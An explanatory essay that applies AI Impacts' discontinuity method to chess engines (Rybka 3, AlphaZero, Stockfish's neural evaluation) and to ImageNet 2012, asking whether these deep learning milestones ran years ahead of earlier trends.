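# Were AlphaGo, ImageNet 2012 and other deep learning milestones jumps above trend?

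## How a jump in technological progress is measured

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn a task from examples rather than follow instructions written by a person. Since 2012 it has produced a string of results that people remember as sudden leaps. Two of the best known are the program AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs, and the wins of AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, against professional players of the board game Go. People also describe leaps in speech recognition, machine translation, protein structure prediction and language models. Whether such results ran far ahead of earlier progress is a separate question from whether they surprised people.

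The programs are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as layers of connected processing units, which researchers call neurons because biological brains loosely inspired them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. In an image program, the first layer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, each later layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, across a very large number of examples. Programmers don't specify what an edge or a face looks like. Early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into more complex patterns such as faces. The learning is called "deep" because the layers are stacked.

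The technique moves easily from one field to another. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) applied the kind of network that had worked well on photographs to Go, representing the board as a 19 by 19 image. A field can therefore receive a partly developed method that people elsewhere spent years improving. This is a reason to look for a jump when the method arrives, though there may not be one.

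### Surprise and trend

Silver and colleagues wrote that a program's victory over a professional on the full-sized Go board was "previously thought to be at least a decade away". This is evidence about expectations, but it doesn't show how fast Go programs had been improving, or whether the people who expected another decade had checked that rate. AlexNet is a reason not to read too much into a milestone's fame. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, put the jump at three to six years, depending on the scale. That estimate was based on only two earlier years of contest results.

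Older technologies such as penicillin offer clearer cases. Penicillin was a hugely important discovery, and in *Penicillin and syphilis*, an early AI Impacts piece, Grace (2015) asked whether it was a break from normal progress or just slightly better than the drug before it. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported no jump of more than ten years in American syphilis cases or deaths. Deaths did become much rarer around the time penicillin was introduced, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using it widely. On a tentative reading of the literature, the older drug seems to have worked about as well in patients who took it, although it was much more unpleasant to take.

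Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which many people credit with transforming the American cotton industry, is a similar case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that the gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each on the same metric, but the most likely explanation may be that records of the machines in between have not survived.

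The intercontinental ballistic missile is a case of the opposite kind, a huge jump that people could have seen coming. When the Soviet R-7 flew in 1957, it put the speed of a military payload across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of trend. But a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can only travel that far if it is already going extremely fast. Grace works out a minimum of about 7,000 knots for the shortest crossing, at a time when the record for aircraft stood in the hundreds. Rocket speeds were climbing faster than aircraft speeds, and anyone who followed both trends could have forecast that the transatlantic record would leap once rockets had the range. (Nuclear weapons, to complete the set, were both a sensation and an enormous jump.)

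### Why AI Impacts went looking for jumps

AI Impacts began collecting such cases in 2015. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reports that its founders came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation, and from the University of California, Berkeley, and that part of its money came from Elon Musk. The group studied ships and cotton because people disagreed, and still do, about whether AI would reach human-level ability gradually or in one abrupt step. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an abrupt step would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or for a single decision to deploy a system to matter enormously. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) AI Impacts also reasoned that,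 if the step is abrupt, extrapolating current trends to a date is less useful than studying how to prepare or how to get some warning.

The history of other technologies could provide a starting estimate of how likely AI progress is to jump. If technologies rarely jump, someone who expects AI to do so needs a specific reason. If jumps tend to occur in particular circumstances, one can check whether AI shares them.

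In August 2015, AI Impacts (2015) offered between $50 and $500 for each good example of abrupt technological progress, and asked entrants to support their examples with a record of performance over time. The ideal example was a jump of more than 20 times a normal year's progress that took less than a year. It also concerned a broad class of things, such as a whole category of software rather than one version of one product. The group then had two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and had already decided to measure jumps in years of progress at past rates. By that measure, nuclear weapons represented about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosive power for a given weight. (The group's later figure is about 7,000.) Because every trend has a rate per year, this unit allows jumps in ships, explosives and image labelling to be compared on one scale.

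### The calculation

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress that arrives well before the date expected from extrapolating the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early it is. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group calculated that number as of December 2019, after an effort that year to make the case studies consistent.

Measuring a jump starts with choosing a metric, because the same invention can be a jump on some metrics and unremarkable on others. A new cotton gin might improve the amount of cotton a machine can clean per minute in perfect conditions, the amount a worker cleans per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injuries. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a 140-character message across the ocean.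 But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace estimates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

AI Impacts ruled out some metrics from the start. It excluded contrived ones, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to a particular street, because anyone can create a jump in them. It also excluded counts that go from zero to one, which it treats as a separate phenomenon. For example, the first scooter of a new brand represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters, since the earlier trend was flat at zero.

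The researchers next decide the shape of the earlier trend. Unless the data very clearly follow another shape, they treat the trend as either linear, where the metric gains the same amount each year, or exponential, where it grows by the same percentage each year. If the curve does not bend upward, they usually choose linear; in ambiguous cases they lean towards exponential. They also choose where the relevant trend begins. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they may calculate the expected rate for a 1992 result from only the period since 1967. The baseline consists of the earlier results and the period used to calculate the expected rate.

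The rate itself is simpler than one might expect. The researchers do not fit a line through all the points. They take the last result before the new one and some earlier result, and divide the difference by the years between them. The rest is a division and a subtraction:

yearly rate = (last value − earlier value) / years between them

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / yearly rate − years since the last value

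In an example from AI Impacts, the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development raises it to 800. That gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five of those years have passed, so the development is 95 years early.

For an exponential trend, the same steps apply to the logarithms of the values. Suppose the two units a year came from a rise from 500 to 600 over fifty years. As steady percentage growth, that is about 0.37% a year, and at that rate the step from 600 to 800 takes about 79 years. The same data then give a discontinuity of 74 years instead of 95.

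The choice of trend can change the size of a jump much more in real cases. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts calculates that it was a jump of around 400 years if ship size grows exponentially. But the warships used as the baseline had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper and steeper as it nears a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

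Because this measure subtracts the elapsed years, it does not count a long stall followed by a catch-up as a jump, however dramatic the catch-up looks to people who lived through the stall. Suppose the 600-unit record stands for a hundred years before somebody reaches 800. The gain is still worth 100 years of progress, but 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. This rule is debatable, because after several decades without progress a reasonable observer might have stopped expecting the old rate, and would then be right to see the catch-up as a break. The rule makes sense for judging whether a technology got ahead of its long-run trend.

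Dividing by the previous rate of progress also matters, especially for AI. The faster a field was already improving, the larger an improvement must be to count as a discontinuity. If the record in the example had been rising by 40 units a year instead of two, the same jump from 600 to 800 would have been five years' progress in five years, and so not a discontinuity.

### Thresholds, thin data and judgement

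The project reports jumps of more than ten years. It calls those under 100 years moderate discontinuities and those of 100 years or more large ones, so the 95-year example is just within the moderate range. AI Impacts sometimes defines the labels by years of progress at previous rates, which would make the example large, but its step-by-step procedure applies them after the subtraction. The thresholds are round numbers with no special significance, and a nine-year jump would still be worth knowing about in a technology that changes the world every three years.

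The researchers consider a new result a possible discontinuity only if there are at least two earlier results, because a single earlier result doesn't show a rate of progress. They also exclude results where they suspect that earlier records are missing, or where the value is too uncertain. Sometimes they can use other evidence to make up for missing records. For example, they had no long record of the world's largest ships to compare with the *Great Eastern*, only one of the Royal Navy's largest warships. But three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest of those warships, so the overall trend cannot have been much steeper than the naval one.

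Requiring only two earlier points is a very low bar, because two points give a rate but don't show how much the metric normally varies. This is one of several statistical weaknesses in the method. To compensate, the project also assessed each jump separately. A researcher, in practice Grace, judged whether the new result clearly departed from a well-formed trend, and the group calls the jumps that pass robust discontinuities. The vaguer the earlier trend, the larger a jump has to be to pass. For example, the data on Western European book production are somewhat noisy and come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the best-guess curve is not very surprising. The project acknowledges that these judgments are subjective, but without them, a break in a smooth hundred-year record would count the same as a wobble in a poor record if both were the same number of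 years ahead of trend.

These measures do not capture a change of slope very well, meaning a lasting change in the rate of progress rather than a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. Sometimes a jump and a change of slope occur together. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the highest temperature at which anything was known to superconduct (carry current without resistance) to a level 140 years ahead of trend, and the yearly gain then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. But AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the land speed record when it measured against linear progress across all records, although the rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. The records followed one another so closely that no single one got far ahead. Changes of slope can also be missed because the researchers keep the old rate after one jump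 but generally start a new trend after two in a row, and then measure later progress against the faster rate.

### Which cases went in

AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps. It gathered around ninety suggestions through Facebook, the question-and-answer site Quora, the bounty, personal contacts and Google Images searches for abrupt-looking graphs. It pursued those for which it could find data and ended with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Roughly half contained at least one jump of more than ten years. Because it did not choose the trends at random, AI Impacts offers that share only as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Famous AI results were selected in a similar way, since people discuss them because they looked abrupt. Comparing them with these trends is therefore fairer than comparing them with technology in general.

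Two of the 38 trends concerned AI: chess programs and the ImageNet contest. Neither showed a jump of ten years, though Grace notes that two trends is not very many. The group has already corrected a good number of small errors in its data and expects many to remain, but Grace would be surprised if the list of ten large, robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

### Error rates and Elo ratings

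Applying the method to AI requires a number that tracks how good the programs are. For recognition tasks, this is usually an error rate, the share of test items that a program gets wrong. ImageNet uses the top-5 error. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that each test photograph has a single correct label out of 1,000 categories, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and it would be unfair to penalise a program for saying so. Programs therefore get five guesses, and the top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five is the correct label. Error rates cannot go below zero, and getting from 50% wrong to 49% is presumably much easier than getting from 2% to 1%. Equal steps in the error rate may therefore not be equal steps in progress, so AI Impacts also tried logarithmic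 and reciprocal scales on ImageNet.

For games the usual number is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.76. *Elo Uncovered* (2023), a paper on using Elo to rate language models, notes that a lead of 400 gives odds of ten to one. In Go, Silver and colleagues equated a lead of 230 points, or a 79% chance of winning, with roughly one amateur rank. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

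The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. A player at 2400 has the same expected score against one at 2200 as a player at 1800 has against one at 1600. This makes Elo convenient for measuring trends, because a gain of 100 points always means the same improvement in expected results against the previous version, and the scale has no floor or ceiling to compress gains. It also means that a rating measures skill only relative to other players. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million games between human players from before and after late 2020, when much stronger chess engines became freely available for players to study with. The share of games drawn, which is higher among strong players, rose by about four percentage points, and players of a given rating now produced results typical of higher-rated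 players in earlier years. Yet ratings hardly changed. If everybody improves together, the differences between their ratings stay the same. The ratings of chess and Go programs are also relative to the pool they were measured in, so a rating from one pool has no fixed meaning in another.

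## Chess engines: a long record with one small jump

Chess has the longest regular performance record of any task in AI, and most of it predates deep learning. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another on standard machines and published their Elo ratings. The top program was rated 1631 at the end of 1984. At the end of 2020, the top program was Stockfish 12, a free program that volunteers develop, with a rating of 3573. The average gain over those 36 years was 54 points a year.

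Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that chess engines gained 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007 and found progress fairly smooth. Faster computers seem to account for about half of the gain, though the estimates are very noisy. A sixfold increase in speed lets a program look roughly one level deeper into the tree of possible moves. In experiments with the program Belle in the 1970s, each extra level added about 200 points for programs rated between 1400 and 2000, and less for stronger programs. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produced roughly linear growth in Elo.

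The most famous event in computer chess left no mark on this line. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue was not on the SSDF list, whose best program that year gained 81 points and reached only 2418. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the top SSDF rating passed the highest human one in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov's record stood at 2851. That was about 49 years after the first program at a beginner's level. (SSDF tied its scale to human ratings through games against people in 2000, so the crossing date is approximate.)

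### The jump of 2008

The top SSDF rating rose 303 points in a year, from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238, held by Deep Rybka 3, at the end of 2008. The largest one-year gain since 1985 had been 134 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the trend as linear and counts the 2008 gain as a discontinuity equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate, the only notable one in an otherwise very regular record. It found no discontinuities of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

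From 1984 to 2007 the top rating rose by 57 points a year, so the 303-point gain equals 5.3 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives a jump of 4.3 years. If the baseline starts in 1985 instead, the rate is 50 points a year and the jump is five years.

However, the jump coincided with a change in hardware. SSDF had tested its leading programs on the same type of computer since 2001, but in 2008 it moved some programs to a machine with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Grace reports that the average program gained 120 points at that time. If Rybka gained the same amount from the new machine, hardware explains 40% of the jump, and the remaining 183 points came from better software.

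Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, also rose sharply when Rybka 3 appeared, although neither changed its hardware. CCRL, run by volunteer testers, adjusts thinking time to match one reference machine, so a faster computer shouldn't raise an engine's rating. Grace found that the jumps on these lists were roughly 120 points smaller than SSDF's, which fits the split between hardware and software. Hardware can't explain the rise on CCRL and CEGT, although the blogger srconstantin, writing in 2017, attributed the 2008 jump to hardware alone.

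The split between hardware and software is still rough. Deep Rybka 3 was the multi-processor version of the program, according to its seller, ChessBase, so it may have gained more from four cores than the average program did. In *Impressive Preliminary Results of Rybka 3*, Thoresen (2008) reported a tester's estimate that a nearly finished Rybka 3 was about 100 points stronger than its predecessor in direct play. By that estimate, software accounts for only a third of the SSDF jump.

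The hardware part was also less sudden than it looks. SSDF kept its 2001 machine while ordinary computers became faster, then switched to a newer one and got several years of hardware improvement at once. On the unchanged machine, the top rating rose by about 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007. Spreading the 120 hardware points over the seven years to 2008 adds 17 points a year, for a total of 55, almost exactly the long-run rate. The software gain was still a jump, because its 183 points would have taken nearly five years at 38 points a year but came in one. That put Rybka 3 about four years ahead of the software trend.

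The top rating then rose only three points, from 3238 in 2008 to 3241 at the end of 2013. If the old trend of 50 points a year had continued from 2007, the rating would have reached 3235 in 2013, so by then the actual rating was only six points above trend.

### AlphaZero

Deep learning came late to chess. According to srconstantin, Giraffe, a neural-network program from 2015, had a rating of only 2412, about level with the SSDF leader of 1997. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its match against Stockfish.

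Stockfish and AlphaZero chose their moves very differently. Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had designed, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It used alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move, and examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero's neural network estimated the likely result from a position and which moves were promising, and its search concentrated on those moves. It learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the result better and to give more weight to the moves that the search had favoured.

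AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games. Whether this was a jump above trend depends on how much better the finished program was than the best one before it. The four-hour figure makes the leap sound enormous, but it only measures how fast AlphaZero learned.

In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none at one minute per move. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at 50 points a year. Stockfish's version was about a year old, so AlphaZero was roughly one year ahead of trend. Allowing for sampling error, the lead could be from about 70 to about 135 points, and even 135 would put AlphaZero less than two years ahead of trend. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish in matches starting from each of the twelve most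 popular human openings.

The size of AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish depended on the conditions. AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, with no obvious way to equate the two. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so a different time limit would have changed the margin.

Conventionally programmed engines soon caught up. In January 2020 Stockfish's developers announced version 11, which still used a handcrafted evaluation, and rated it 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. A few months earlier, Stockfish had beaten a descendant of Leela, another neural-network engine, in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Two years after AlphaZero, it was unclear whether neural networks had any advantage in chess.

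### Neural evaluation inside Stockfish

A cleaner test came on 6 August 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network to the program. They kept the alpha-beta search but replaced the handcrafted scoring of positions with a small network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program updates only the affected parts of the network, which makes it fast enough for an ordinary processor. The method, called NNUE, came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess.

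The old and new versions could run on the same machine, so hardware cannot explain the difference between them. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 very fast games, and 89 points over 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that version 12, which also included other improvements, was about 130 points stronger than version 11.

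Computer Chess Index (2026) rates every recent Stockfish version on one unchanged computer, so the jump can be compared with Stockfish's earlier progress. The table compares version 12 with a baseline that runs from version 8 (November 2016) to version 11, which came out seven and a half months before version 12. The last column gives the rate of progress from version 12 to version 18 (January 2026).

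| Time per player in Computer Chess Index tests | Elo a year before | Gain in version 12 | Years ahead of trend | Elo a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, plus 0.08 per move | 39 | 168 | 3.7 | 42 |
| 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move | 32 | 105 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 144 seconds, plus 1.12 per move | 41 | 90 | 1.6 | 25 |

So the neural network produced a real jump, worth about two to four years of progress and similar to the one in 2008. One participant in the 2020 forum thread *SPCC* guessed that ordinary development would need about three years to catch up. Afterwards, the rate of progress was about the same as before in the fastest games and lower in the slower ones, so there is no sign of a lasting acceleration.

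The jump shrinks as games get longer and disappears at tournament speed. SSDF gave each program two hours for its first 40 moves, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019). When Stockfish 12 replaced Stockfish 10 at the top of its list in 2020, the top rating rose by 44 points, slightly less than the average yearly gain. A deep search may compensate for a cruder evaluation because it calculates consequences that the evaluation would otherwise have to estimate.

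Much of the benefit of neural evaluation arrived gradually. The network began with a lead of about 90 points over the handcrafted evaluation. By August 2023, when the developers removed the handcrafted evaluation from the code, the lead had grown to about 250 points, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Later releases brought further gains of ordinary size. Stockfish's developers reported up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, added up to 44.

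### Draws and changing lists

These recent figures are harder to interpret than the older ones, because the best programs now draw most of their games. A draw counts as half a win, so frequent draws pull both players' scores towards 50% and their ratings towards each other. Suppose the stronger of two programs wins three out of every four games that have a winner. Its lead is 191 Elo points if they never draw (a 75% score), but only 35 if they draw 80% of their games (a 55% score).

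Stockfish 17.1 led CCRL's May blitz (fast chess) list with a rating of 3792 (CCRL, 2026). The next nine programs were within 40 points of it, and each of the ten drew between 75% and 90% of its games. Banks (2024) explains that CCRL starts games from balanced openings, and that the top programs search so deeply that they have difficulty beating one another. Draws are also a reason to be cautious about interpreting the end of the SSDF record. Its top rating rose by only 13 points from 2020 to 2023, while successive versions of Stockfish gained 189 points in the fastest games on the Computer Chess Index machine and 91 in the slowest.

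Could draws have hidden a much larger jump in 2020? One way to check is to ignore them, as a contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* recommends. In Stockfish's two tests of the neural network, wins and losses alone give leads of 181 and 271 points, two or three times the official figures. But the earlier rate of progress would also be higher on this scale, since leaving out draws always widens the gap between two players. Even if the earlier rate were only 32 points a year, the lowest in the table, 271 points would be a little over eight years of progress. The jump was therefore probably well under ten years on this scale too. (The method fails completely for AlphaZero's match. With 28 wins and no losses, the calculated lead is infinite.)

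To avoid draws, many testers now start games from openings that strongly favour one side and have each program play both sides. In a test Pohl (2026) ran this way, White won 14,231 of 39,000 games and Black won 41. Stockfish gained 94 points between version 16 (June 2023) and version 19, about 30 a year.

Even then, the measured gain depends on how the tester scores the games. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports 500 games between a September 2026 version of Stockfish and version 15, from April 2022. The newer version is 131 points stronger if each game is scored separately, and 307 points stronger if each pair of games from the same opening counts as a single contest. That implies progress of either 30 or 70 points a year.

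A change of rating list can also create a jump by itself. At the start of 2012, CEGT's top programs all lost around 200 points at once. Grace concluded that the list had adjusted its method, since the programs of 2011 were still available and could not have become weaker. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and at 3829 in a similar variant called Chess324. A chart that continued SSDF's final rating of 3586 with CCRL's 3792 would show a rise of 206 points, about four years of progress at the old rate, only because the list changed.

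## ImageNet 2012 and image recognition

ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that made deep learning famous, had run only twice before AlexNet won it in 2012. AlexNet's lead is easy to measure, but with so short a record it is hard to work out how fast the field had been improving. Chess programs, by contrast, had decades of ratings before neural networks arrived.

ImageNet is a database of about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Paid online workers checked the photographs by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* describes the yearly contest that ImageNet's creators built from part of the database. In the main task, teams trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 categories, then used them to label at least 100,000 new photographs whose correct labels the organisers had withheld. The score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs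 for which the correct label was not among the program's five guesses. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. The organisers rechecked 1,500 test images and found five labelling errors, so mistakes in the official labels hardly affect the results.

### What AlexNet changed

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 learned only the last step of the task. People designed the earlier steps, in which the program measured features such as edges and textures in small patches of the photograph and summarised them as one long list of numbers. A fairly simple classifier then learned to match these lists to categories.

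AlexNet learned every step from the raw pixels. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It is a convolutional network, so its early layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter responds to one pattern wherever it occurs. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so the network needs far fewer weights than one that connects every pixel to every neuron, and is easier to train. AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, with 60 million weights in all.

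Researchers had known about such networks since the 1980s, but large ones needed more computing power and more labelled images than anyone had. The Toronto team trained theirs on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that carry out many calculations at once. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the photographs. The team also used a simple rule for each neuron's output, which was zero if the total input was negative and the input itself otherwise. In a smaller test network, this rule cut the training steps needed to reach a given error by a factor of six.

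The network had 60 million weights but only 1.2 million training photographs, so it could have fit those photographs closely without learning anything that carried over to new ones. To prevent this, the team trained it on cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. They also switched off a random half of the neurons in two of the layers at each training step, a technique called dropout.

### Three, four or six years

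AI Impacts compared AlexNet's error with those of the two earlier winners. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At 2.4 points a year, a fall of 9.4 points would take 3.9 years, which is 2.9 years longer than it took. The table repeats the calculation with the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error. The reciprocal is the number of photographs a program labels for each mistake.

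| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Years of progress in 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 error | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2, error in percent) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These round to AI Impacts' results of three, four and six years. The jump grows with each row because the second and third scales weight improvements at low error rates more heavily.

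### A baseline of one interval

All three figures are based on the single interval from 2010 to 2011, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point higher, at 26.8%, AlexNet would have been 6.4, 8.6 or 11.8 years ahead of trend, depending on the scale. If the error had been one point lower, AlexNet would have been 1.5, 2.2 or 3.2 years ahead.

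Chance in the selection of test photographs probably doesn't explain the 2012 jump. The test set had 100,000 images, and Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9% confidence interval for AlexNet's error at 16.0% to 16.8%. Changes to the categories are a bigger concern when comparing years. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories for 2011, and in 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds.

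Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested their network on the 2010 photographs, which avoids this problem. On that set, the 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%, the best method published since then had 25.7%, and AlexNet had 17.0%. These figures put AlexNet 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years ahead of trend. But the 17.0% came from a single network, while the contest entry averaged the predictions of five, which cut the error on the 2012 photographs from 18.2% to 16.4%. If averaging had helped as much on the 2010 photographs, the jump would have been 3.2, 4.7 or 6.8 years, close to AI Impacts' results.

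Who entered the contest may matter more. Eleven teams took part in 2010 and only four in 2011, and the 2010 winner, the electronics company NEC, was not among the four. Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 by cutting its error from 33.6% to 25.8%, a gain of 7.8 points in a year, although the record improved by only 2.4. A University of Tokyo team went from 36.0% in 2011 to 26.2% in 2012, a gain of 9.8 points, which is slightly more than AlexNet's improvement on the record. Teams using the older methods were therefore sometimes improving very quickly, but they were catching up, which is easier than setting records. They also seem to have reached a limit. In 2012 Tokyo, Oxford and Xerox all had error rates between 26.2% and 27.1%, a little worse than Xerox's the year before.

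Without AlexNet, Tokyo would have won in 2012. Tokyo's result was a 2.0-point improvement for the older methods in two years, or one point a year. At that rate, AlexNet's 9.8-point lead over Tokyo equals 9.8 years of progress on a linear scale. The logarithmic and reciprocal scales give 12.7 and 16.9 years. These figures need no adjustment for elapsed time because both results are from the same contest. By this measure, AlexNet passes the ten-year threshold on two of the three scales.

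This calculation probably understates how fast the older methods were improving, because the 2012 photographs seem to have been harder. Amsterdam's team reported, in a description ImageNet published with the results, that its new program's error was about 8% lower than its 2011 program's on the same validation images. Yet its official error fell by less than 5%, from 31.0% to 29.6%. Xerox reported an improvement of about 2% from better training, but its official score got worse. AlexNet's single-network error was also about one percentage point higher on the 2012 photographs than on those from 2010. If Amsterdam's 8% was typical, the older methods were still improving about as fast as the record had between 2010 and 2011, when the winning error fell by 8.5%. At 8% a year, AlexNet's lead over Tokyo equals about five and a half years of progress, which seems a better estimate than ten or more.

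### A jump or a steeper slope

The results of later winners show whether progress went back to the old rate after 2012. The figures for 2015 and 2017 are from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error on the same task at about 5%.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
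| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 1.3 (two years) | 37% (two years) |

In 2012, when AlexNet won, the winning error rate fell by nearly twice as many percentage points as in any other year. As a share of the previous year's error, that fall looks ordinary compared with those that followed. Over the next three years, through 2015, the winning error fell by an average of 40% a year, slightly more than in 2012.

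On the logarithmic scale, 2012 looks like the first year of a much steeper slope. AlexNet was four years ahead of the 2010–2011 trend, and ResNet, three years later, was 18 years ahead of it, so a calculation that stops in 2012 leaves out most of the gap. On the raw scale, the gap grew only from three years to five, because an error rate that starts at 16.4% can't fall far. On the reciprocal scale, it grew from six years to 69.

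At first, srconstantin described progress on ImageNet as levelling off, but corrected this after looking at the logarithm of the error. On that scale, srconstantin saw roughly linear improvement from 2010 to 2016, with a discontinuity in 2012. The winners' errors don't fit this description very well, since they fell only 9% in 2011, far less than in any year from 2012 to 2015. The description could still be right if 2011 was an unusually slow year, which is possible because NEC was absent and only four teams competed.

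Other teams adopted the new method almost at once. In 2013 nine of them beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, so some of the faster progress may have come from extra effort.

### Object detection and older contests

PASCAL VOC was an older contest that began in 2005 and had only 20 categories. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reviews its results from 2008 to 2012. One of its tasks was detection, in which a program had to find and name the objects in a photograph. Detection was scored by mean average precision, which is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

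PASCAL VOC's organisers sometimes ran new programs on earlier years' photographs, which makes its scores easier to compare across years than ImageNet's. Grace found that progress in detection was slow in 2011, with some scores falling. A neural network system then took the lead on this benchmark too. It was R-CNN, from the University of California, Berkeley, which picks out regions of a photograph that may contain an object and applies a network like AlexNet to each of them. The size of R-CNN's jump depends heavily on the baseline. Almost any gain would look like many years of progress at 2011's rate, but like fewer years if the baseline included the faster years before it.

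ImageNet added its own detection task in 2013, and the Amsterdam entry won with 22.6%. R-CNN reached 31.4% on the same test, but it had also trained on the photographs from the main contest. Those extra photographs added 1.3 and 3.4 points to the scores of two other systems. Subtracting those gains from R-CNN's 8.8-point lead leaves between five and eight points attributable to the method, although a neural network may have gained more from the extra photographs than those systems did.

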